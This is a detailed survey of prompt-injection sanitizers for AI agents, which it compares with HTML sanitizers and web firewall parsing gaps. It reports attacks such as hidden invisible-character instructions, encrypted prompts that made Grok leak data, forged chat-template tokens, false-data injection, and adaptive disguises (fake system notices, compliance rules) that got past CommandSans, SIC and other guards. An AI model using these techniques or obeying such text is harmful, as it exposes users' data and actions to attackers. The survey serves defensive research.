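
Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML* announced that Firefox was the first browser to ship the standardized API. Firefox 148 added it on 24 February 2026. Google's *New to the web platform in February*, on web.dev, lists support in Chrome and Edge from version 146 and none in Safari. WebDX's *Sanitizer API* still lists Chrome and Edge as unsupported, but Google's own site is probably more reliable about Chrome support. Sites need another sanitizer for Safari users until Safari supports the API.

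Browser makers have also made the old method safer. On 20 May 2025, the HTML standard changed so that browsers encode angle brackets in attribute values when they write a tree out as text. Bentkowski (2025), in *HTML spec change*, reports that the change arrived in Chrome 138, and Mozilla made it in Firefox 139. The change makes it harder for a quoted value to become a tag on the second parse, and websites benefit without changing their code. But browsers still write out the contents of several elements, including style blocks, without encoding them, so some opportunities for mutation remain.

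Sites that sanitize on a server can't avoid the second parse, because the server sends pages to the browser as text. Klein and Johns recommend that these sites use a strict Content Security Policy as a second defence. The policy can stop a script from running even if the sanitizer lets it through, but many sites struggle to adopt a strict policy because it would block outside code they depend on.

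## When the sanitizer and the language model read content differently

An agent sanitizer has to predict how a language model will read its output, much as a sanitizer on a web server has to predict how a visitor's browser will parse a page, but no standard specifies how models read. The closest web precedent is the web application firewall, which checks traffic on its way to an application somebody else built.

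### How web application firewalls misread requests

A web application firewall inspects each request before it reaches a website and blocks those that match known attacks. To apply its rules, it must parse the request into fields. The application then parses the same request with different code. If the two parsers place a field's boundaries differently, the firewall may check the wrong part of the request for the attack.

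In *WAFFLED*, Akhavani, Jabiyev and colleagues (2025) searched for such disagreements between five firewalls and seven web frameworks, the toolkits developers use to build applications. The firewalls were AWS WAF, Microsoft Azure WAF, Google Cloud Armor, Cloudflare WAF and ModSecurity. A program generated requests containing simple attacks that all five normally blocked. It then changed the material around each attack, such as headers and field separators, but not the attack itself.

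The program tested 373,670 requests in three formats. A request counted as a bypass only if the firewall let it through and the application then found the attack in it. Without the second condition, more than half of the altered requests could have counted, because most firewalls forward malformed requests they can't parse, and applications often reject those requests.

After discarding requests with unnecessary alterations, the researchers had 1,207 bypasses. Of these, 557 used JSON (a common text format for data), 351 used the format for web forms with file uploads, and 299 used XML. The researchers counted each pairing of a firewall with a framework separately, so one trick can appear several times in the total. The bypasses affected all seven frameworks and four of the five firewalls. The fifth firewall, AWS WAF, had none, which suggests that careful parsing can prevent the problem.

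The firewalls already had rules against these attacks, so adding more rules would not have helped. All 1,207 also count as bypasses under this report's definition, because the attacks would have reached an application even without a firewall.

### Where an agent's sanitizer and model can diverge

Agents offer more opportunities for such mismatches, because content often goes through several conversions before the model reads it.

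The first conversion is tokenization. Models read tokens instead of characters, and different model families divide text into tokens differently. CommandSans, for example, uses XLM-RoBERTa's tokenizer, while the agent in many of its tests used GPT-4o, which has a different one. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) notes that unusual input can create a mismatch between a string and its tokens. A filter that checks one may miss something in the other.

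Text can also contain characters that people can't see but models can process. *Reverse CAPTCHA* (Graves, 2026) tested five models from OpenAI and Anthropic on two ways of hiding instructions in such characters. GPT-5.2 followed 21% of the instructions hidden the first way and 0.1% of those hidden the second way, while Claude Opus 4 followed 18% and 43%. Letting Claude Opus 4 run code raised its overall rate from 7% to 51%. These figures overstate the danger from an ordinary web page, because most of the tests gave the model hints about the hidden text. With no hints and no code tool, no model followed more than about 1% of the instructions. The risk therefore depends on the agent's model and tools, which the sanitizer's developer may not know. Removing every invisible character is the cautious choice, but it breaks some emoji, as well as text in scripts that need these characters.

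A web page's source, the page a person sees and the text an agent reads can all differ. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes browser agents that strip out HTML tags and invisible content, then give the model a summary with a label for each remaining element. A sanitizer that checks the source therefore checks different text from what the model gets. Some hidden text may survive this conversion. Embrace The Red's 2024 post *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* mentions hiding text from human readers by changing its font colour. When agents use screenshots, their models can also read words inside a picture that a text sanitizer never receives.

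A sanitizer may also skip fields that the model reads. Zscaler's sanitizer exempts field names, which is reasonable because Zscaler's software defines them, but the exemption would be riskier with a tool that let outsiders choose them. The sanitizer also doesn't protect text that goes into a tool, such as search terms, which the server validates separately.

Some content becomes readable only after the filter has checked it. In August 2026, the security company Adversa AI publicized an attack on xAI's chatbot Grok that used a web page containing encrypted instructions and the means to decrypt them. According to SecurityWeek's *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini*, guardrails check text without running code, so they could not detect the harmful instructions while they were encrypted. When a user asked Grok about the page, Grok decrypted the instructions in its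 own code environment, followed them and sent private data to an outside address. Adversa had told xAI on 3 June and tried twice more in August, but received no response. Grok was still leaking data at the time of the reports, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

A sanitizer might catch such an attack if it also checked the output of the agent's code tool, where the decrypted text would appear. Another option is to flag text that looks encoded. *Broken-Token* (2025) proposes counting characters per token, because tokenizers split ciphers and other encodings into many more, shorter tokens than ordinary text. This method would probably flag legitimate encoded data too.

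Filters can be unreliable even on visible text. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) found that rewording instructions in English barely changed the verdicts of general-purpose guards. Every guard whose verdicts shifted was more sensitive to translation than to rewording. An agent's model may be much better at processing a language than the small model that filters its input.

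### Why this is harder than filtering HTML

Delimiters are characters that separate one part of a text from another. The HTML standard specifies which characters can open a tag or end a quoted value, so a website can encode all of them in text from outside sources.

Choi and colleagues call these delimiters deterministic, because a parser either recognises one or doesn't. Language models also respond to what the researchers call probabilistic delimiters, which ordinary software treats as plain text. A model may take one for a boundary because it infers structure from patterns, so an inexact imitation can be enough. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) notes that people use language models partly because the models can interpret unfamiliar instructions, so restricting what influences a model may also make it less useful.

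#### False data instead of false instructions

Choi et al. studied an attack in which the attacker passes off false data as trustworthy. Suppose a tool returns an email's sender address, which the mail service fills in, and its body, which the sender writes. If the model treats part of the body as a separate email from a colleague, it may act on a message that the colleague never sent.

When an attacker plants false data rather than instructions, the agent is still doing what the user asked, so a filter that looks for stray instructions may find nothing wrong. In a modified version of AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 as the agent's model, conventional injected instructions succeeded 0.2% of the time and false data 49.1%. The detector Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 35% of the injected instructions but none of the 108 false-data attacks. The researchers also demonstrated the attack on six real products,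 including Claude in Chrome, Codex and Gemini CLI, and reported the flaws to the developers.

#### What sanitizing achieved and what it cost

Choi and colleagues tested six models from the second half of 2025 outside any agent to isolate the effect of probabilistic delimiters. The models answered simple questions about tool outputs, such as who wrote the first comment. Some outputs were JSON and others were page summaries like those browser agents read. The sanitizer deleted characters that resembled delimiters, such as quotation marks and brackets, from the untrusted fields. The table shows each result without and then with the sanitizer. Utility is the share of questions the model answered correctly when there was no attack.

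| Model | JSON: ASR | JSON: utility | Web summaries: ASR | Web summaries: utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% → 3.0% | 84.8% → 67.9% | 100.0% → 8.3% | 97.8% → 68.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% → 0.0% | 83.0% → 70.5% | 100.0% → 0.0% | 97.8% → 73.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% → 0.0% | 81.2% → 71.4% | 33.3% → 0.0% | 100.0% → 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% → 1.5% | 83.9% → 70.5% | 60.0% → 26.7% | 100.0% → 77.8% |
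| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% → 1.5% | 84.8% → 69.6% | 33.3% → 0.0% | 97.8% → 67.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% → 3.0% | 83.9% → 72.3% | 93.3% → 18.3% | 97.8% → 80.6% |

In the main JSON tests, the outside text was correctly escaped, so an ordinary parser would have read it as the contents of one field. It still often fooled the models. With GPT-5.2, imitations based on other characters succeeded 36% to 43% of the time, about as often as the main version. A developer therefore can't make outside text safe just by handling a fixed list of characters.

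The sanitizer greatly reduced the attack success rate, but this result is probably close to a best case because the sanitizer removed the characters that the researchers already knew worked. Even so, more than a quarter of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded with web summaries.

Utility fell by 10 to 17 points on JSON and by 17 to 31 points on web summaries. Legitimate text such as web addresses and file paths contains many of the same characters as the attacks, so the sanitizer damaged both. Choi and colleagues scored answers by matching them against the expected text, which penalises small changes. An agent that needs only the gist of a page might lose less, but one that opens files needs exact paths.

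### Delimiters that can be listed

Language models do have one small set of exact delimiters. The software that runs a chat model uses reserved tokens to mark where a system message (the developer's instructions), a user's turn or a tool result begins. For open-weight models, which anyone can download, the text of these tokens is public.

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) examined 256 tokenizers from widely downloaded chat models. Every one could convert text that spells out a reserved token into the real token, even when the text came from an outsider. The setting that developers usually recommend as a fix left 57% of the tokenizers vulnerable, mostly because it missed markers for tool calls and reasoning.

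The researchers' own fix processes outside text with an encoder that cannot produce reserved tokens. Like correct HTML encoding, this provides a guarantee, and it doesn't change the text. But the guarantee covers only the tokens, so a model can still mistake ordinary text for a boundary.

Yang and colleagues compared their fix with three simpler filters on five models. One filter deleted the markers' text, another masked it with a placeholder, and the third replaced its characters with lookalikes. Each attack carried the same instruction. The table shows the average ASR.

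| Attack | No defence | Delete | Mask | Replace characters | Tokenizer fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 62.5% | 62.2% | 62.2% | 62.3% | 62.4% |
| Imitation markers | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| Forged user turn | 99.9% | 74.6% | 77.8% | 94.7% | 92.8% |
| Forged system message | 46.9% | 64.5% | 61.8% | 59.7% | 68.0% |
| Forged tool result | 33.1% | 34.0% | 64.4% | 23.8% | 7.4% |

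Imitation boundary markers succeeded 93% of the time, making them nearly as effective as real ones, even though they never became reserved tokens. None of the defences made any difference.

The forged system messages are more relevant to whether filters create attacks. All three filters raised this attack's success rate, by 13 to 18 points, so each must have caused successes in at least that share of attempts. This is stronger evidence than the rise in CommandSans's travel results, because another version of that sanitizer showed no increase there. Masking also nearly doubled the success rate of forged tool results, although only two of the models had the markers needed for that test.

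A likely explanation is that the real markers made the forged system message less persuasive than a plain instruction. When a filter deleted them, the attack became much like a plain instruction and succeeded about as often. The tokenizer fix had the same side effect. Attackers would gain little from this, since a plain instruction already succeeded 62.5% of the time with no defence, and imitation markers did even better. But it shows that a filter can make text more dangerous by removing exactly what it was designed to remove.

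These tests used a system message that only described the task. On two of the models, adding a sentence telling the model to treat the user's message as data stopped nearly all the plain instructions, but forged user turns still succeeded at least 98% of the time. The tokenizer fix reduced the forged turns' success rate to 50% on one model and 23% on the other. The fix is therefore more useful alongside other defences than these averages suggest.

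### Making both components read the same thing

#### Converting content to one form

A developer can convert content to a standard form before checking it. Akhavani and colleagues built a tool that does this for one web-form format. It parses each request strictly, rejects anything that breaks the rules, and writes a clean version from the parsed data. When they tested it on 63 of their bypasses, it rejected 55 and rewrote the other eight, which Cloudflare's firewall then blocked. Strict rules can cause problems for customers whose software sends non-standard requests, and the researchers acknowledge that vendors must balance security against compatibility.

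Standard forms also help guards that check an agent's actions. *ToolRosetta* (2026) found that writing the same tool calls as program code instead of in the usual format shifted the results of four specialized guards by 21 to 47 points. Converting the calls back with a forty-line parser removed the shift. This worked because the conversion was reversible, which is not true of arbitrary code or of calls described in prose. Emails and web pages are mostly prose, so a sanitizer can standardize their characters and layout but not their meaning.

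#### Passing on only structured values

A stricter approach is to extract the values a task needs and discard the surrounding text, as in Yu and colleagues' parsing defence. *One Word Opens the Gate* (2026) tested this on models that decide whether to allow an agent's action. Attacks that added text to a field succeeded 53% of the time when the model received the whole field, and never when it received only the parsed value. But attacks that used confusing values still succeeded 20% to 50% of the time, depending on the model.

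Ordinary code that applied the same policies to the same values made no mistakes under either attack. A developer who can parse the input well enough to protect a model may not need the model for that decision.

Extraction is less reliable when a language model has to do it. Choi and colleagues tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model extracts values from untrusted text and a separate model chooses the agent's actions. Without CaMeL's rules on how the agent may use those values, attacks using false data still succeeded 25% of the time, because the false data caused the extracting model to return the wrong values.

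#### Parsing once

The other way to avoid a mismatch is to interpret the content once and pass on only that interpretation. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, studied this for tool calls, which a guard approves and a separate program executes. Of 55 pairs of parsers, 43 read different values for an important field in at least one test input. In one demonstration, the guard approved the cancellation of the user's own flight reservation, but the program cancelled another customer's, and the log recorded only the approved cancellation. This attack required control of a component that could alter the call before it reached the guard.

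Three defences failed against an attacker who knew about them: strict validation, comparing two parsers, and checking a call but then forwarding the original text. Parsing each call once and executing only the parsed result, limited to the fields in the tool's approved description, stopped all 7,412 crafted inputs.

The browser's setHTML() method relies on the same principle and produces a finished tree. A content-rewriting sanitizer is similar in that the agent reads only the sanitizer's version, but that version is text that the agent's model has to interpret again. This is true even of Rennervate, which uses the agent's own model to find injections, because the model then reads the text again without the deleted words.

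Developers can avoid some mismatches by running the sanitizer after the last conversion, on the exact text the model will receive. The sanitizer then won't miss labels or fields that an earlier step added, but the model may still interpret the text differently than the sanitizer does.

#### Marking trusted data

Developers can also make trusted data harder to imitate, without editing the untrusted text. Choi and colleagues added random codes to the names of trusted fields so that outsiders couldn't predict the names. In the AgentDojo tests, this cut the success rate of attacks using false data from 49.1% to 28.7%, while utility fell only from 86.5% to 83.3%. Most of the attacks that still worked added a false item to a list, such as an extra transaction in an account history. The agent included the item in a total even though the item's code was wrong.

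Only the strictest version of CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from and restricts what the agent can do with it, stopped every false-data attack in these tests. With that version, the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks.

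## How sanitizers hold up when attackers target them

An attacker who knows that an agent has a sanitizer can write text that targets both the sanitizer and the agent. Most published scores come from fixed attacks that weren't designed around the defence. Some of these scores are perfect, such as the Tool-Output Firewall's attack success rate (ASR) of 0% on AgentDojo. When researchers designed attacks against the sanitizers, every one let some through, and a few stopped hardly any.

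### Filters that read hostile text

A sanitizer built on a language model can be attacked in the same way as the agent, because nothing forces the model to treat an attacker's text only as material to clean. Das and colleagues tried a second-order attack on GPT-4, using text that included a reason to skip the passage containing the real instruction. GPT-4 returned everything unmarked.

An attack like this normally bypasses the sanitizer. The sanitizer creates a vulnerability only if its output is more dangerous than its input. That seems more likely when the sanitizer writes new text, because an attacker may be able to influence what it writes.

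CommandSans's small classifier, SIC's test sentence and the Tool-Output Firewall's lack of tools all limit second-order attacks, but none rules them out. An attacker can still cause the classifier to mislabel instructions, or cause SIC's rewriter to treat an attack as ordinary information even as it removes the test sentence. The firewall's model can't send an email, but its output goes to an agent that can.

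### Human attackers against CommandSans

Das and colleagues asked expert attackers to beat CommandSans in an interactive challenge against an email agent that could read, search and send messages. An attacker could put one email in the inbox, and the agent then received a fixed request to summarise emails about the bank UBS. The attack succeeded if the agent sent the summary to an outside address or sent someone else a message the attacker had specified.

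The attackers could see the agent's source code, its prompts and the contents of the inbox. Only the classifier's trained weights were secret. After each submission, the attackers saw what the agent had done and which words the sanitizer had removed. They could also switch the sanitizer off.

| Defence | ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.37% | 98.03% |
| CommandSans | 2.82% | 99.72% |
| CommandSans, stronger version | 1.69% | 99.44% |

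The paper mentions 360 submissions, but its percentages match 122, 10 and 6 successes out of 355. The researchers therefore probably ran the same submissions through all three set-ups, which would make the comparison unusually fair.

Two strategies got past the sanitizer. One broke up key words with punctuation, so the classifier missed commands the agent could still follow. Das and colleagues then trained the stronger version on text with random extra characters, and report that it stopped every previously successful variant of this attack. The other strategy presented the attacker's goal as a third party's compliance rules instead of an instruction. It worked against both versions, and Das and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of detecting instructions.

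These explanations don't account for all six successes against the stronger version, since at most three submissions (less than 1%) used the second strategy. The agent's randomness may explain the rest, or retraining may have made the classifier miss attacks it used to catch.

The 1.69% figure also doesn't measure performance against adaptive attackers. Das and colleagues trained the stronger version after the challenge, so nobody could study its mistakes and try again.

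### The three-stage test of the Tool-Output Firewall

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested their firewall and PromptArmor on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with attacks that became harder in three stages. They began with one of AgentDojo's standard attacks. If it failed, they tried seven ways of disguising the instruction as trustworthy background information, some of which included an obvious attack as a decoy. If those failed, a language model revised the attack over ten rounds, using information about the defence, feedback from it, and examples of earlier successes and failures.

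The first three columns of figures show how much each stage added to the total ASR.

| Defence | Standard attack | Disguised instructions | Adaptive attacker | Total ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Tool-Output Firewall | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

Bhagwatkar and colleagues attribute the difference to the firewall rewriting the whole output instead of cutting out a suspicious passage. They developed both the firewall and the attacks, so an independent test might give a different gap. Still, the attack success rate against their firewall rose from 0% to 30%, and 12.5 points of that came from fixed disguises, before any adaptive search.

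In one published example, the firewall's model removed the decoy but kept the real instruction, which its output described as apparently legitimate information about the user. The agent then sent the attacker's message.

The test has no success rate for the full attack against an undefended agent. Without a defence, the standard attack alone succeeded in 60.6% of Slack cases. The 75.5% rate with PromptArmor is higher, but this doesn't show that PromptArmor made the agent less safe, because the attackers had two further stages in which to succeed.

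Ten rounds of revision may also be too few to find a defence's limits. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks of up to 500 rounds in which the attacker wrote to the model directly, as a user would. The strongest model-based defences collapsed after 247 to 277 rounds. Nothing leaked past a filter on the system's output in 15,000 attacks.

### SIC's worst case

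Walter and colleagues tested SIC against a stronger attacker that knew the whole system and developed a separate attack for each test case. A language model repeatedly altered candidate attacks, guided by a genetic algorithm, which keeps and varies the most successful ones. The researchers ran this attack on a subset of AgentDojo with no defence, with SIC, and with four other defences.

| Defence | ASR | Median queries per successful case |
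|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 58 |
| Protect AI's detector | 81% | 81 |
| PromptGuard | 75% | 45 |
| MELON | 71% | 110 |
| PIGuard | 49% | 82 |
| SIC | 15% | 126 |

SIC did much better than the others, and successful attacks on it took about twice as many queries as attacks on the undefended agent. This seems to be because it combines checks. In a separate test, an attack got past SIC's detector on its own in 99% of artificial cases, or 35% when the detector also checked the text in pieces. Many of those texts no longer worked as instructions after rewriting, and only 4 of 144 attacks on AgentDojo's banking tasks succeeded.

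The attacks that beat SIC mostly avoided direct commands. Some presented the malicious action as part of a structured work plan, some imitated official system notices, and others described a made-up technical fault that made an extra step seem necessary. Similar disguises worked against CommandSans and the Tool-Output Firewall. A sanitizer that looks for instructions has trouble with text that gives an agent a reason to act without telling it to.

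Walter and colleagues excluded attacks that only make the agent stop, so the 15% doesn't include them. Those attacks could matter in practice because SIC halts the agent when a check fails.

The 15% for SIC and the 2.82% ASR for CommandSans measure different things, so they don't show that SIC is weaker. The CommandSans figure is the share of individual submissions that worked, while SIC's is the share of cases in which a long search eventually found an attack. Finding three successful attacks on SIC typically took more queries than there were submissions in the whole CommandSans challenge.

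### Newer adaptive tests

*PIArena* (Geng, Yin and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest adaptive test of sanitizers from that year. Its lead author also led the work on PISanitizer, so the researchers had little reason to make that defence look bad. They used 13 datasets of questions, summaries and other text tasks. The attacker tried to get the model to include content such as phishing links, advertisements or false error messages in its answer.

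The adaptive attacker rewrote each injection using ten strategies, then revised the ones that failed. It made an injection subtler if the defence had caught it, and more forceful if the model had ignored it. The table gives average attack success rates (ASRs) for two fixed attacks and the adaptive one. DataFilter is another sanitizer.

| Defence | Combination of standard tricks | Plain injected task | Adaptive attack |
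|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72% | 56% | 99% |
| PISanitizer | 4% | 11% | 86% |
| DataFilter | 22% | 37% | 58% |
| PromptArmor | 58% | 50% | 92% |

PISanitizer's developers argued that the more strongly an instruction influences a model, the easier it is to detect. Of the two fixed attacks, PISanitizer stopped the more conspicuous one more often, which fits this claim. But the adaptive attacker usually found wording that influenced the model and that PISanitizer didn't remove.

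DataFilter's 58% average overstates its robustness. On SQuAD, a set of short question-answering texts, 93% of adaptive attacks succeeded. The average is lower because few attacks succeeded on some of the long texts, but DataFilter also damaged ordinary work on those texts. With no attack present, it reduced utility from 100% to 34% on a task that involved finding the right passage.

These results come from a small model, Qwen3-4B, answering questions. A stronger model acting as an agent might resist more of the attacks. In the same paper's tests of undefended models on SQuAD, the plain injected task succeeded 86% of the time against Qwen3-4B and 31% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

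Even a high attack success rate in adaptive tests may understate what a better attacker could do. *PISmith* (2026) tested a language model trained to resist injections, which is a different kind of defence from a sanitizer. Three automated search methods succeeded in 11% to 21% of cases on average. An attacker model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards attempts that work, succeeded in 87% of cases with one attempt and in nearly every case with ten. It had trained on only 100 examples from one dataset.

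Fixed rules did better in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a test on 2,350 blogs, documents and forum pages. The full set of defences included removing hidden text and risky attributes from HTML, and standardising unusual characters. With all of them in place, the ASR was 4.3% for the original attacks and 5.4% for an adaptive set. Fixed rules don't follow instructions, so an attacker can't use instructions to stop them removing hidden text. But rules like these don't remove instructions in ordinary visible words, so the low rate doesn't show how they would perform against the disguises that beat SIC.

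#### Small failure rates add up

Agents that run unattended may encounter many attacks. *Safety Does Not Compose* (2026) gives the standard formula for the chance that at least one succeeds, where ε is the chance of failure each time and N is the number of times:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − ε)^N

If a defence fails 5% of the time, an attack is more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts. At CommandSans's 2.82% failure rate, an attacker would need 25 hostile emails to reach the same odds. This calculation assumes the attempts are independent. Resending the same failed email would probably help less than the calculation implies, but an attacker who learns from each failure could do better.

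### Problems with the benchmarks

Bhagwatkar and colleagues think the most important problem with current benchmarks is that their attacks are weak. Fixed wording and obvious formatting make the attacks easy for a language model to detect. They also found errors that distort the scores even when the attacks are reasonable.

AgentDojo sometimes replaces information that the agent needs with the attack. In one task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injection has overwritten the amount and payment details, so no defence could make the task possible. Some of the scoring is also too strict. For example, a task to send Alice a summary counts as failed if she receives any extra message, even if the summary reached her.

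Fixing these problems in AgentDojo raised GPT-4o's utility under attack, with no defence, from 60.9% to 72.2%, but its attack success rate hardly changed (34.2% before and 34.3% after). AgentDojo's utility scores therefore seem less reliable than its attack success rates, and some of the utility loss that researchers attribute to attacks comes from flaws in the benchmark.

Agent Security Bench has the opposite problem. It counts an attack as successful if the agent uses one of the attacker's tools, but it adds those tools to the agent's plan even when the agent didn't choose them. Removing this step cut GPT-4o's ASR from 67.5% to 9.3% without the firewall and from 16.3% to 2.6% with it. The firewall still stopped most of the remaining attacks, but its apparent benefit shrank from 51 percentage points to 7. The correction mattered much less for Llama 3.3 70B, whose undefended ASR fell from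 62.6% to 52.9%.

The same benchmark measures utility by checking whether the agent called certain tools. Llama scored 100% by calling every tool available. InjecAgent, another common benchmark, doesn't measure utility, so a sanitizer that deleted everything would get a perfect score.

*No More, No Less*, the study that tested SIC on command-line tasks, adds that existing security benchmarks don't require agents to use instructions they find while working. A sanitizer can therefore remove all such instructions without losing points.

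Scores also depend heavily on which fixed attack is used. PromptArmor's developers reported an attack success rate of 0.47% on AgentDojo. When Datta and colleagues tested it with four simple attacks, the rate ranged from 12.5% to 58.2%, and was highest for text falsely stating that the user's task was already finished.

### Did any attack succeed more often with a sanitizer?

Most of the adaptive tests don't allow a comparison of the same attack with and without the sanitizer.

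| Test | Undefended ASR reported? | Same attacks with and without the sanitizer? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommandSans challenge | Yes | Apparently | 34.37% without, 2.82% with |
| Three-stage Slack test | No | No | 30.0% with the firewall, 75.5% with PromptArmor |
| SIC's worst case | Yes | No, tailored to each defence | 75% without, 15% with |
| PIArena's adaptive attack | Yes | No, tailored to each defence | 99% without, 58% to 92% with |
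| *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* | Yes | Yes | The undefended system did worst |

None of these overall results shows a sanitizer increasing the ASR. In SIC's test, the ASR was 81% with Protect AI's detector and 75% with no defence. But that detector blocks text rather than editing it, and the attacks were different, so the increase was probably due to chance or a luckier search. Small increases for sanitizers deserve the same caution. On WASP, a set of web-agent tasks, the ASR was 38% with PISanitizer and 37% with no defence, a difference of about one case in 84.

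#### The travel tasks again

Larger increases appear in the CommandSans paper's standard tests. On AgentDojo's travel tasks with GPT-4o, the weaker version of CommandSans roughly doubled the ASR. A second sanitizer, which Das and colleagues trained for comparison to recognise attacks instead of instructions, raised it more, to 27.9% (39 successes in 140 cases, compared with 16 for the undefended agent). Both sanitizers still reduced GPT-4o's ASR across AgentDojo as a whole.

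The increases were larger for sanitizers that left more of the attack in place. The comparison sanitizer deleted only about 55% of the tokens that GPT-4 had marked as instructions in AgentDojo's tool outputs, less than the weaker version of CommandSans did. The stronger version deleted the most and showed no increase. Missed instructions alone could explain why one sanitizer did worse than another, but they can't explain why two did worse than no sanitizer. Partial deletion may have made some attacks more convincing.

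Results on InjecAgent suggest that a sanitizer could make an attack more effective by removing a conspicuous opening that demands obedience but leaving the malicious request. Without a defense, GPT-4o followed 8.6% of the plain requests, but only 3.5% when the same requests had such an opening. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found a similar difference, and suggest that newer models have learned to ignore such obvious attacks. With the comparison sanitizer, the attack success rate rose slightly to 4.5% for the conspicuous attacks and fell to 5.1% for the plain ones.

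The filter would have created this vulnerability, but an attacker would gain little from it because they could send the plain request instead. The evidence is also weak. The travel results compare both sanitizers with the same undefended run, so if that run had unusually few successful attacks by chance, both sanitizers would look worse than they are. Neither CommandSans version raised the ASR on the conspicuous InjecAgent attacks.

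#### An instruction that the filter decoded

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also describe a single case that looks more like the web failures. They took one of AgentDojo's standard attacks, which the firewall normally removes, encoded it in an unusual way, and placed it in a hotel's reviews. The firewall's model detected the encoded text and reported removing it, but it had translated the instruction into plain English and included it in the cleaned text. The agent then booked the hotel the attacker wanted.

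The firewall had turned obscure text into a readable instruction, much as jsdom turned harmless encoded text into working markup. But GPT-4o may have been able to decode the text on its own, in which case the attack could have worked without the firewall. The researchers don't report testing the attack without it. Most of the other encodings they tried failed because the firewall removed them or the system didn't accept the characters.

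Repeating the hotel booking several times with the firewall off would show whether the firewall created this attack. For CommandSans, Das and colleagues may already have the necessary runs. If they replayed the same submissions in every set-up, their records would show whether any of the ten submissions that beat the sanitizer had failed against the undefended agent.

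## Rewriting, blocking and limiting actions compared

Attackers who targeted the published sanitizers got past every one of them at least some of the time, and rewriting can also damage harmless text. The main reason to accept these risks is that the alternatives may be worse for the user. A blocking guardrail can discard a whole page or end a whole task, and limits on actions can stop an agent from doing its job.

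### The case for rewriting

Das and colleagues argue for sanitizing rather than blocking because a sanitizer's false alarm removes a few words, while a blocking guardrail's false alarm can make the agent fail its task. In their AgentDojo tests, the stronger version of CommandSans lowered the attack success rate (ASR) to below 4% with GPT-4o and two other models. This table shows the share of tasks each agent completed when not under attack.

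| Agent's model | No defence | Blocking detector | CommandSans, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69% | 7% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 8% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 9% | 74% |

A sanitizer has no obvious way to make an agent better at harmless tasks, so GPT-4o's eight-point gain is probably due to chance. The other models' losses of four or five points could be too.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues ran a similar comparison for their Tool-Output Firewall, which rewrites every tool output. They used AgentDojo and τ-bench, a benchmark of long conversational tasks to which they added attacks that steal data. The agent again used GPT-4o.

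| Benchmark | Defence | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| AgentDojo | Blocking detector | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| AgentDojo | Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| AgentDojo | Tool-Output Firewall | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |
| τ-bench | None | 51.7% | 47.4% | 56.1% |
| τ-bench | Blocking detector | 6.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% |
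| τ-bench | Repeating the user's request | 52.2% | 46.1% | 52.7% |
| τ-bench | Tool-Output Firewall | 59.1% | 63.9% | 0.0% |

The firewall did much better than the detector on both benchmarks. On τ-bench, the agent with the firewall did better under attack than when it was not attacked. This is hard to explain, and it is a reason to give little weight to the firewall's apparent gain in utility. Reminding the agent of the user's request after each tool call leaves the content unchanged. It halved the ASR on AgentDojo without reducing utility, but hardly helped on τ-bench.

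### Why the blocking detectors scored so differently

On AgentDojo, agents with a blocking detector completed half of their usual tasks in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests, but only a tenth in Das and colleagues' tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used the detector that comes with AgentDojo, while Das and colleagues used a newer one called Sentinel and stopped the agent whenever it flagged anything. No attacks succeeded with Sentinel, compared with 8% with the built-in detector, so Sentinel was probably much more likely to flag text of any kind. The undefended agents' scores also differed, at 83% and 69%, so the test conditions can't have been identical.

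False alarms add up over a task. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, put the average AgentDojo task at about 3.5 steps. If a detector wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless tool outputs, and each flag ends the task, the share of *k*-step tasks that survive is:

(1 − f)^k

At 3.5 steps per task, a 10% survival rate implies that the detector flagged about 48% of harmless tool outputs, and a 50% survival rate implies about 18%. These are rough estimates because tasks vary in length and a detector's mistakes aren't independent. But no developer would want a detector that flags even 18% of harmless outputs. A detector with a 1% false-positive rate would let about 97% of these tasks finish.

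The benchmark results therefore reflect those particular detectors more than blocking in general. Sentinel reduced utility far less on Agent Security Bench. Without an attack, GPT-4o's utility fell from 73% to 62% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 93% to 90%. When every case included an attack, though, both agents' utility fell to zero. Blocking itself caused that loss, because an agent that stops at each detected attack can't finish the user's task.

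The CommandSans comparison also changes both how the system finds suspect text and what it does with it. A fairer test would use the same detector throughout and compare blocking flagged items with cutting out the suspect passages.

### The case for blocking

A blocking guardrail passes on either the original text or none of it, so no edit can change an account number, drop a deadline or translate an encoded instruction into plain English. The guardrail may still be a language model that an attacker can fool, but it returns only a verdict, so the attacker can't use it to write text that the agent will read. A wrongly blocked page is also easier to notice than a wrongly deleted sentence.

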